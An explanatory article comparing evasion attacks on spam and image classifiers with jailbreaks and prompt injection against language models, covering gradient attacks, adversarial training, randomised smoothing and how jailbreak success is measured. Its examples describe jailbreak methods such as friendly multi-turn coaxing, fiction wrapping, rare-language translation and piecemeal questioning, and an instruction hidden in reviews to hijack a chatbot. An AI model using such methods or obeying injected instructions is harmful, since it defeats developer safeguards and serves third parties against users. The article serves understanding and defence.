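# How jailbreaks differ from evasion attacks, and why there are many kinds of jailbreak

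## What are evasion attacks and jailbreaks?

An evasion attack is a change to an input that causes a deployed machine-learning model to make a wrong prediction. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to produce something its developer has restricted. Both are studied in adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. In both, the attacker works only through the input to a model that has already been trained.

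Spam is a simple example of evasion. Suppose a filter moves an email advertising cheap watches to the spam folder. The sender changes some of the wording, tries again on a test account, and keeps changing it until the email lands in the inbox, still advertising the same watches at the same price. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, 2007) proposed doing this with synonyms, since a word that counts heavily against an email may have a synonym that does not.

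Language models have since made the rewording cheap. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite old spam in a less aggressive tone, at about 0.17 cents an email. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught all of these emails in their original form. When the emails carried only minimal headers (the technical lines above the message, such as sender and date), SpamAssassin passed 101 of 137 rewritten emails, or 73.7%. With the original headers it passed 107 of 1,135, or 9.4%. The 137 emails are a small share of the spam, because without full headers SpamAssassin had let through 91% of it before any rewording. Replacing suspicious words one at a time from a dictionary succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a test in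 which rewording by language models also cut detection by Gmail's filter and by Proofpoint, a commercial product.

As an example of a jailbreak, imagine an online bookshop with a chatbot that recommends novels and has been told never to reveal how they end. A customer asks who the murderer is in a detective story, and the chatbot declines. The customer then says they read the book years ago and only want to check their memory of the last chapter. After a few friendly messages about the plot, the chatbot names the murderer. The customer only typed messages into the chat window, without breaking into the shop's computers or altering the model. The novel's ending is a harmless stand-in for what developers actually restrict, such as help with building a phishing website.

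### What the models produce

A spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It usually does this by first calculating a score. In an example from Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, the model gives each email a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the email is spam. The filter's operator chooses a threshold, and emails that score above it go to the spam folder. At a threshold of 0.5, emails scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go there, but at 0.95 only the second does. An operator who worries more about losing real mail than about letting spam through will set a high threshold.

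The watch seller only needs an email that scores just under the filter's threshold. Researchers call the reworded email an adversarial example, and they call the filter's mistake of labelling spam "not spam" a false negative. The change can be as small as a letter. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six neural network filters by swapping or deleting letters, replacing or removing words, and inserting whole sentences of the kind found in ordinary mail. However, *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) points out that a person still reads the email after the filter has passed it, and that a scatter of unrelated words is likely to make that person suspicious.

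A language model produces text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities make up the probability distribution over the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, bases its account of large language models on this distribution. A program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

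Suppose the customer has just asked for the murderer's name. The chatbot's distribution might give "Sorry" a probability of 70% and "The" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the program picks "Sorry", the next distribution will favour words that continue an apology. If it picks "The", the answer may continue as "The murderer is", and then a name is most likely to come next.

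A setting controls how the program picks the next token. The program can always take the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. A lecture in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* shows the difference with sentences that begin "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", while pure sampling ends up with "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise is to sample only from the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability. In the lecture's example, this gives a sentence about Paris's stunning architecture.

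Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens that were already likely, and a high one spreads it out, so that unlikely tokens come up more often. At any temperature above zero, the same question can get different answers. The bookshop chatbot may decline to name the murderer, then name him when it gets the same message five minutes later.

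### What holds the chatbot back

The shop's instruction about endings is in the system prompt, text that the developer places before everything the customer types. A system prompt can set the chatbot's job, tone and rules. The model receives it as tokens in the same sequence as the customer's messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this arrangement. Because instructions and data share one channel, an attacker can put instructions where the developer expected only data.

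Safety training changes the model itself. A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This gives it many abilities, including some the developer does not want it to use. Further training then teaches it to refuse certain requests. In the version that Vassilev and colleagues describe, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A refusal is also text that the model generates token by token, and safety training makes that text much more probable after some requests than after others.

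How much more likely a refusal becomes depends on the model. In Josten and Weis's spam experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused between a fifth and a quarter of the requests to reword an email. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, blocked nearly 95% of the same requests.

Many developers add a guard classifier, a separate model that reads the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both, and blocks what it classes as forbidden. It can catch things that safety training missed, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that guard classifiers can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the chatbot.

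An ordinary chatbot would have no safety training about detective novels, so only the system prompt would stop it from revealing the ending. Suppose the bookshop's developer has also trained the model to refuse requests for endings and added a guard classifier that checks the model's answers for spoilers. A customer who wants the murderer's name then has to get past the system prompt, the training and the classifier.

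### The NIST definitions

The NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, divides AI systems into predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It sorts the attacks on each by the attacker's goal.

Evasion is a type of integrity violation against predictive AI, which means it forces a system to perform badly at its intended task and to give the predictions the attacker wants. Other attacks on predictive AI aim to make a system unavailable to its users or to extract private information from it. Vassilev and colleagues define an evasion attack as one that produces an adversarial example, an input whose classification the attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with a very small alteration. The watch advertisement fits this definition because its sender wanted it classified as "not spam".

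For generative AI, the taxonomy keeps availability, integrity and privacy and adds another aim, enabling misuse, which means getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Jailbreaks fall under this aim. The glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and works by sending it prompts. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, which often harms the main user.

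Vassilev and colleagues include both system prompts and safety training among the restrictions that a jailbreak bypasses. The bookshop customer's attack is therefore a jailbreak by NIST's definition, even though spoiling a novel does little harm. If the customer had instead got the chatbot to recite its system prompt, that would still be a direct prompting attack, but NIST would classify it under privacy.

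Both halves of the taxonomy distinguish these attacks from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before deployment.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, as with the bookshop customer and the watch seller. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Many developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and testers use white-box access to find out how a system performs against the best-informed attacker. White-box access can also help in attacking models whose parameters are secret, because some attacks transfer, which means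 they work on models other than the one they were found on. A jailbreak that works on many different requests is called a universal jailbreak. In the bookshop example, this would be a wording that gets the customer the ending of any novel in the shop.

### How researchers count successes

Most research on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate. Measuring it requires a set of forbidden requests, an attack method, a target model (the model under attack) and a judge, which decides whether an answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Some methods also use an attacker model, a language model that writes the attack prompts and revises them based on the results. An attempt is one full try at a request, which is one message in a single-turn attack and a conversation of several messages in a multi-turn attack.

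"Attack success rate" usually means the share of requests that got a forbidden answer, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out. The two can differ widely. Suppose a tester asks the bookshop chatbot about the endings of 50 novels and makes five attempts at each. If 20 of the endings come out, each on a single attempt, the rate is 40% by requests and 8% by attempts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) instead divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the number of all conversations. Its judge was a guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, and three people checked a subset of the classifier's labels, settling disagreements by majority vote.

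The choice of judge can matter more than the unit. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three openly available models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results with several judges. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back into English. A judge that counted any answer without a stock phrase of refusal as a success scored this attack at 96.0%. A language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The first judge would count such answers as successes because they contain no stock refusal.

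Differences in strictness alone do not explain why the judges disagree, because their order partly reversed for a different attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction. The measured success rate for that attack was zero with a classifier trained on human preferences and 37.3% with the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues do not say which was right, since that would require independent labels for the individual answers.

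The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that some, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, didn't violate the developers' rules under any reasonable reading. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any attack, which may be due more to the choice of requests than to weaknesses in the models.

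Even with good requests, a judge can make two equally safe models look different if it makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks succeed half the time on both models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge misses more successful jailbreaks on one model and counts more failed ones as successes on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

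## How does an evasion attack work, and what stops it?

Much of the research on evasion is about image classifiers. An image is a list of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly, whereas a spammer has to swap whole letters or words. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel.

Let x be the photo, y its correct label and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

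f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the model should give. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack could succeed by making the model confuse a German shepherd with a Doberman, which may not mean much.

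Researchers usually measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number in the photo by up to 8 levels out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with a fixed budget can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of an ℓ2 budget. When the numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

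Both norms approximate the requirement that a person would still give the image its original label. The watch seller has no such convenient measure. Vassilev and colleagues name this as the main difficulty with text, where an attacker has to change whole characters or words while keeping the meaning.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker can change each number by 0.05. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The total drop is 0.5 for an image with 100 numbers and 50 for one with 10,000, even though each number still changes by only 0.05.

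*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if an attacker can change each of n numbers by up to ε, and the weights have average size m, the score can move by εmn. Random noise moves the score much less because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If the attacker in the example chose the direction of each change by coin toss, the score would typically move by about 0.05 with 100 numbers and 0.5 with 10,000.

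A deep neural network has no single list of weights to read the right directions from, but an attacker with white-box access can calculate them. Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each number in the image, how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

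adversarial example = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ is the network's parameters, and ∇ₓL is the gradient. The attack needs only one gradient calculation per image. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made a simple classifier of handwritten digits get 99.9% of them wrong. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read these digits easily. On an ordinary photo, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label from GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

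Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier above. If so, a network should respond linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the response was less linear in that direction than in a random one, which counts against linearity as a full explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features of images that do not match what people perceive. Still, inputs with thousands of numbers give an attacker so much room because many small changes can add up to a large effect.

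### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step based on the gradient at the original image, but the gradient may be quite different by the end of that step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard way to test a classifier.

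The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It calculates the gradient there and moves every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a number has now moved further from its original value than ε allows, the attack sets it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Then it repeats. In symbols, with Π for the projection and xₜ for the image after t steps:

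xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

If a pixel's original value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, the value has to stay between 92 and 108. If the attack starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. In a deep network, the gradient for this pixel may change sign as the other pixels change, and then the value starts to fall.

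Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Testers now usually add other methods, often by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that finds more failures. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

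### Attacks through the model's answers

Most attackers outside a laboratory have only black-box access, so they cannot calculate gradients. Some services return a confidence score with each label, which lets an attacker estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the input and measuring how the score changes.

An attacker who sees only the classifier's label can start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original in random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The watch seller with a test account is in this position, since the account shows only whether an email reached the inbox. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

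Transfer attacks reduce the need for queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, sometimes on the target's answers, uses white-box methods to make adversarial examples against the substitute, and sends them to the target. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who used a model of their own to get past Proofpoint's email protection.

A transferred attack is often weaker than a direct one. Mądry and colleagues measured this on a network they had trained to resist attacks, which classified 87.3% of ordinary test photos correctly. Seven steps of projected gradient descent against the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. When they ran the attack on a separate copy trained the same way and transferred the results, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had only ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, so the attack had almost no effect. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore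 needs a substitute trained similarly to the target.

### Attacks in the physical world

An attacker targeting a camera-based system usually can't edit the image file, so they have to change the object in front of the camera. Researchers have done this with black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and with printed glasses frames that misled face recognition. Distance, angle and lighting vary between photos, so a pattern calculated for one photo is likely to fail on the next. Expectation over transformation addresses this by simulating many such views and adjusting the pattern using the average gradient across them.

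People who attack deployed systems for money tend to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector that uses several models to analyse images of web pages and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and there was no sign that they had used gradients or any other optimisation. The sample left out pages that the detector had confidently passed or blocked, so it does not show how common adversarial examples are in phishing generally.

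The face recognition service ID.me also found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes, and photos or videos of other people in the second half of 2020. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

### Defences that later attacks broke

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences for image classifiers. Most either train the classifier on adversarial examples, add a detector that rejects suspicious images, or try to clean each image before classifying it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Researchers broke these defences in batches, with ten detection methods in 2017, thirteen defences in 2020 and nine more in 2022, because, according to the paper,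 they don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution worth publishing.

Athalye and colleagues explained why so many of these defences had seemed effective in their own papers. They examined nine that had been accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless to an attacker. A defence might pass each image through a step that has no usable gradient, or transform it at random so that the gradient is different every time. Projected gradient descent then fails to find adversarial examples, so the classifier appears robust even though they still exist.

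Modest changes to the attack were enough to get around these defences. If a cleaning step returns almost the same image it received, the attacker can run the image through it as normal but leave it out when calculating the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as with the road signs. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 5% for five of the defences, and to 9% and 55% for the other two.

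The paper also lists warning signs for testers. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks work better, the gradients are probably misleading. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed, because it can replace the image with a different one. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure isn't evidence that the defence works.

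Attackers have continued to adapt to defences. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that JPEG compression, an early idea for wiping out small changes to an image, leaves accuracy close to zero once the attacker accounts for it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that attackers can also adapt to defences that adjust a model's output to mislead score-based attacks. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) targets a defence proposed in 2024 that adds dummy classes to the classifier.

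Language-model agents can now automate some of this work. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the papers and code of 51 defences and asked for adversarial examples to defeat them. The best agent of early 2025 defeated 21% of the defences. Another agent defeated 75% of a set of 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises, so messy research code accounted for some of the difficulty.

Researchers choose which defences to attack, so the broken ones are not a random sample. But a defence that nobody has broken may be one that nobody has seriously tried to break. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

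### Adversarial training

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the one that held up best without obfuscating its gradients was adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues. The developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two parts:

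minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the evasion attack, a search for the change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. The developer repeats both parts for every batch of images, so that each attack targets the current version of the network.

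Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with their one-step attack, and their digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise instead, the error rate was still 86.2% or higher. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because random noise rarely pushes in the direction an attacker would choose.

Training against a one-step attack can also fail, because the attack produces a narrow range of examples and the network may learn to resist only those. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained this way with a budget of 8/255 correctly classified 84.89% of ordinary photos but 0.00% of photos altered by AutoAttack.

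Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photos in ten classes, against attacks that used seven steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 8/255. Under a stronger attack of 20 steps, the network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, meaning that it still classified that share of the test photos correctly. Larger networks did better. Very small networks trained this way gave every image the same label.

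Robust accuracy on this benchmark has since risen to about 75%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. The most robust of the 98 models listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached 75.28%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% after training mostly on images made by an image generator. So even the best of these classifiers get about a quarter of the photos wrong when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 levels.

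The remaining gap may be smaller than it looks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a test in which three people classified the 2,629 attacked photos, out of 10,000, that a leading model had got wrong. Assuming they would have classified the other photos correctly, their average accuracy would have been about 90%. The attack had evidently made some photos hard for people too, which the budget is supposed to prevent. Three people are a small sample, but the paper also projects that model accuracy will level off near 90% as computing power and data quality increase.

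Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The leading model in Bunzel's review classified 93.6% of unaltered photos correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model. Part of that difference comes from the choice of network, so Bunzel also compared 184 robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark and the type of budget. An operator who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the lost accuracy.

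The protection also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks has limited resistance to changes measured in other ways.

### Randomised smoothing

Even the best result from adversarial training shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The defender can start with any classifier f. They add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classify each copy with f, and return the most common label.

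Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a value drawn from the curve has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. On the scale used earlier, that is enough to change about 400 pixels by 8 levels each.

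A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues used this overlap to work out which classifier would lose the most votes, given only that it labels at least a share pA of the original cloud correctly. With two classes, that classifier's share of correct votes after a change of size ‖δ‖ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of size 0.32 could cut the share from 90% to 74% at worst. At 0.64, the share could fall to 50%, and the majority can flip. The result cannot be improved without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would fail.

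Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photo and left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. Getting a label without a radius takes about 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. When the vote is too close, the method gives no answer.

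On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers gave a correct label with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the photos, and of at least 3.0 for 12%. Larger radii require more noise, which makes photos harder to classify. Without any attack, the classifier used for the 0.5 radius was right 67% of the time, and the one used for the 3.0 radius was right 44% of the time.

Within its radius, the guarantee holds against every attack, including white-box attacks and ones not yet invented. It applies to one input at a time and only means that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can also have a certificate. An attacker may also make the vote so close that the classifier gives no answer, which could be useful if the aim is to disrupt a system.

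*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guaranteed radii are also small, typically smaller than changes people cannot see. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows every number in a CIFAR-10 photo to move by 8 levels, which is a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, well outside the radius of 0.64 in the example. Cropping the image of a phishing page or masking part of it would usually change it much more, so a certificate of this kind would not have covered the attacks the researchers found in the commercial detector.

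## What makes a jailbreak a different problem?

An attacker who alters a photo starts from an image with a known correct label and may change it only slightly. The bookshop customer starts from something they want to find out, and they can type whatever they like. To write their problem in the same form as the evasion problem, let q be the request ("who is the murderer?"), s the shop's system prompt, M the target model and J the judge. The judge reads an answer a and returns 1 if the answer is both restricted and responsive to the request, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's task is to

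choose a prompt p that maximises Pr[ J(q, a) = 1 ], where a is a random draw from M(s, p)

The judge has to check both that the answer contains restricted information and that it responds to the request. The ending of a different novel is restricted, but the customer didn't ask for it. If the chatbot describes the suspects without saying who did it, it responds to the request but reveals nothing restricted. A confident answer that names the wrong character is harder to classify, because a judge who hasn't read the book would probably count it as a success even though the customer has learned nothing.

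The program samples each answer, so the attacker tries to maximise the probability of getting the one they want. Suppose the plain question gets the murderer's name 1% of the time and a friendlier version gets it 20% of the time. The friendlier version is the better attack, even though it fails four times out of five. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, likewise reports the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, its figures from November 2026 were 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

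In a multi-turn attack, the attacker chooses a rule π that picks each message mₜ based on the conversation so far:

mₜ = π(q, m₁, a₁, …, mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where each aₜ is a random draw from M(s, m₁, a₁, …, mₜ)

The attacker wants the rule that makes the judge most likely to count the whole conversation as a success. For example, the customer might ask about a later chapter whenever the chatbot answers freely and go back to an earlier one whenever it declines. The rule can be a person's judgement or an attacker model.

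Neither version has a counterpart to the constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A model accepts a limited amount of text, and a service may close the account of someone who keeps trying, but the prompt can differ from the plain request as much as the attacker likes.

| | Evasion attack | Jailbreak | Consequence for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label or score | Content or help that the developer has restricted | The model has to withhold some content and still answer ordinary requests |
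| Constraint on the input | In research, a budget ε; in practice, the input must still serve its purpose | Any text the service accepts | There is no radius to certify |
| What counts as success | The label is wrong | A judge finds the answer restricted and responsive | The defender has to define a violation before measuring anything |
| Form of the output | A label or a number | Text of any length, sampled token by token | Checking for a refusal isn't enough, but the defender can also screen the answer |
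| Memory across messages | Usually none | Earlier messages and answers are part of the input | Checks on single messages can miss an attack |
| Skill needed | From cropping a picture to calculating gradients | From ordinary conversation to long specialist work | Attackers may have no technical training |
| Who bears the harm | People who rely on the classifier | Often people outside the conversation | The user has no reason to report a success |

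### Why there is no radius to certify

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change a photo. It also determines the correct output, because researchers choose ε so that every photo within the budget should keep its original label. The defender can then aim for the same output across the whole region, and randomised smoothing guarantees this within its radius.

An image attack can have far more possible inputs than a jailbreak. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photo can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, each can take up to 17 values, so there are about 10^3,780 altered versions of the photo. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are only 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. A certificate can still cover the altered photos because they all lie close to one original and share its label, so the number of possible inputs isn't the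 obstacle to certifying a model against jailbreaks.

Prompts that a chatbot should refuse don't cluster in this way. Suppose the bookshop's developer measures distance by the number of changed words and proves that the chatbot will refuse every prompt within one word of "Who is the murderer?" The chatbot would then also refuse "Who is the author?", which any bookshop should answer. The guarantee still wouldn't cover a customer who writes a long paragraph about a half-remembered last chapter, because that prompt is far outside the radius. A larger radius would block more legitimate questions, and the customer could still get outside it by writing something longer.

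Much of the evasion outside research also has no ε limiting how much the input can change. The people who cropped and blurred images of phishing pages set no such limit. But their pages still had to fool visitors, and the watch seller's email still has to advertise watches, because both attackers want the input itself to reach someone. A jailbreak prompt only has to get an answer from the model, so it can be long, odd or unreadable to anyone else.

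That also gives the defender an advantage. However strange the prompt is, the answer has to contain something the attacker can use. A guard classifier can check the chatbot's answers for the murderer's name, however the customer got it, although it may miss an answer in code or another language.

### Memory, skill and harm

A customer who knows that one of six characters is the murderer could ask whether the gardener is innocent, then whether the doctor is, and so on. Each answer reveals little, but five are enough to identify the murderer. A classifier that checks each exchange separately might reasonably pass all five. The defender therefore has to screen the whole conversation, which takes more computation, and decide how much the answers may reveal together.

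An ordinary customer can attempt a jailbreak, whereas projected gradient descent requires some programming and access to a model's parameters. But defenders who can't rule out jailbreaks can still make them laborious and expensive. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was under $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held.

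Skill at jailbreaking is also different from skill at using the result. Someone who can talk a chatbot into writing an attack program may not know how to run it, and an expert in computer security may be poor at getting around refusals.

The harm from a jailbreak often falls on people who never see the conversation. If a chatbot helps someone build a phishing website, the victims are the people who later type their passwords into it. The user got what they asked for and won't complain, so the developer has to find out from its own monitoring or from outside researchers. With evasion, the person who relied on the classifier often notices the mistake, for example when an advertisement for watches reaches their inbox.

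### Prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Suppose the bookshop chatbot reads customer reviews before recommending a novel, and a writer hides an instruction in a review telling it to recommend the writer's own books. A customer who asks for a good detective story then gets a recommendation that serves the writer. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, which introduced an industry consortium's jailbreak benchmark, describes jailbreak attempts as deliberate efforts "by users" to get past safety guardrails. The writer's attack does not fit that description, because the writer is not the user and recommending a book is not restricted.

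The model's input is (s, u, d), where u is the customer's message and d is the text of the reviews. A jailbreaker controls u, and the review's writer controls part of d. The writer succeeds if the model follows their instruction instead of doing what the customer asked. A judge therefore has to know whose instruction the model followed, because the recommendation alone may look normal.

This difference gives the developer other ways to defend the chatbot against instructions hidden in reviews. They can train the model to treat reviews only as information, or have it ask the customer before taking an important step. Neither helps much against a jailbreak, because the customer is entitled to give the chatbot instructions and would confirm them. The two attacks can also produce the same output. A hidden instruction could make the chatbot reveal endings to everyone, which is restricted content,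 but the attack would still come from a third party and would spoil the customers' reading.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. A few trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationalities in real time.

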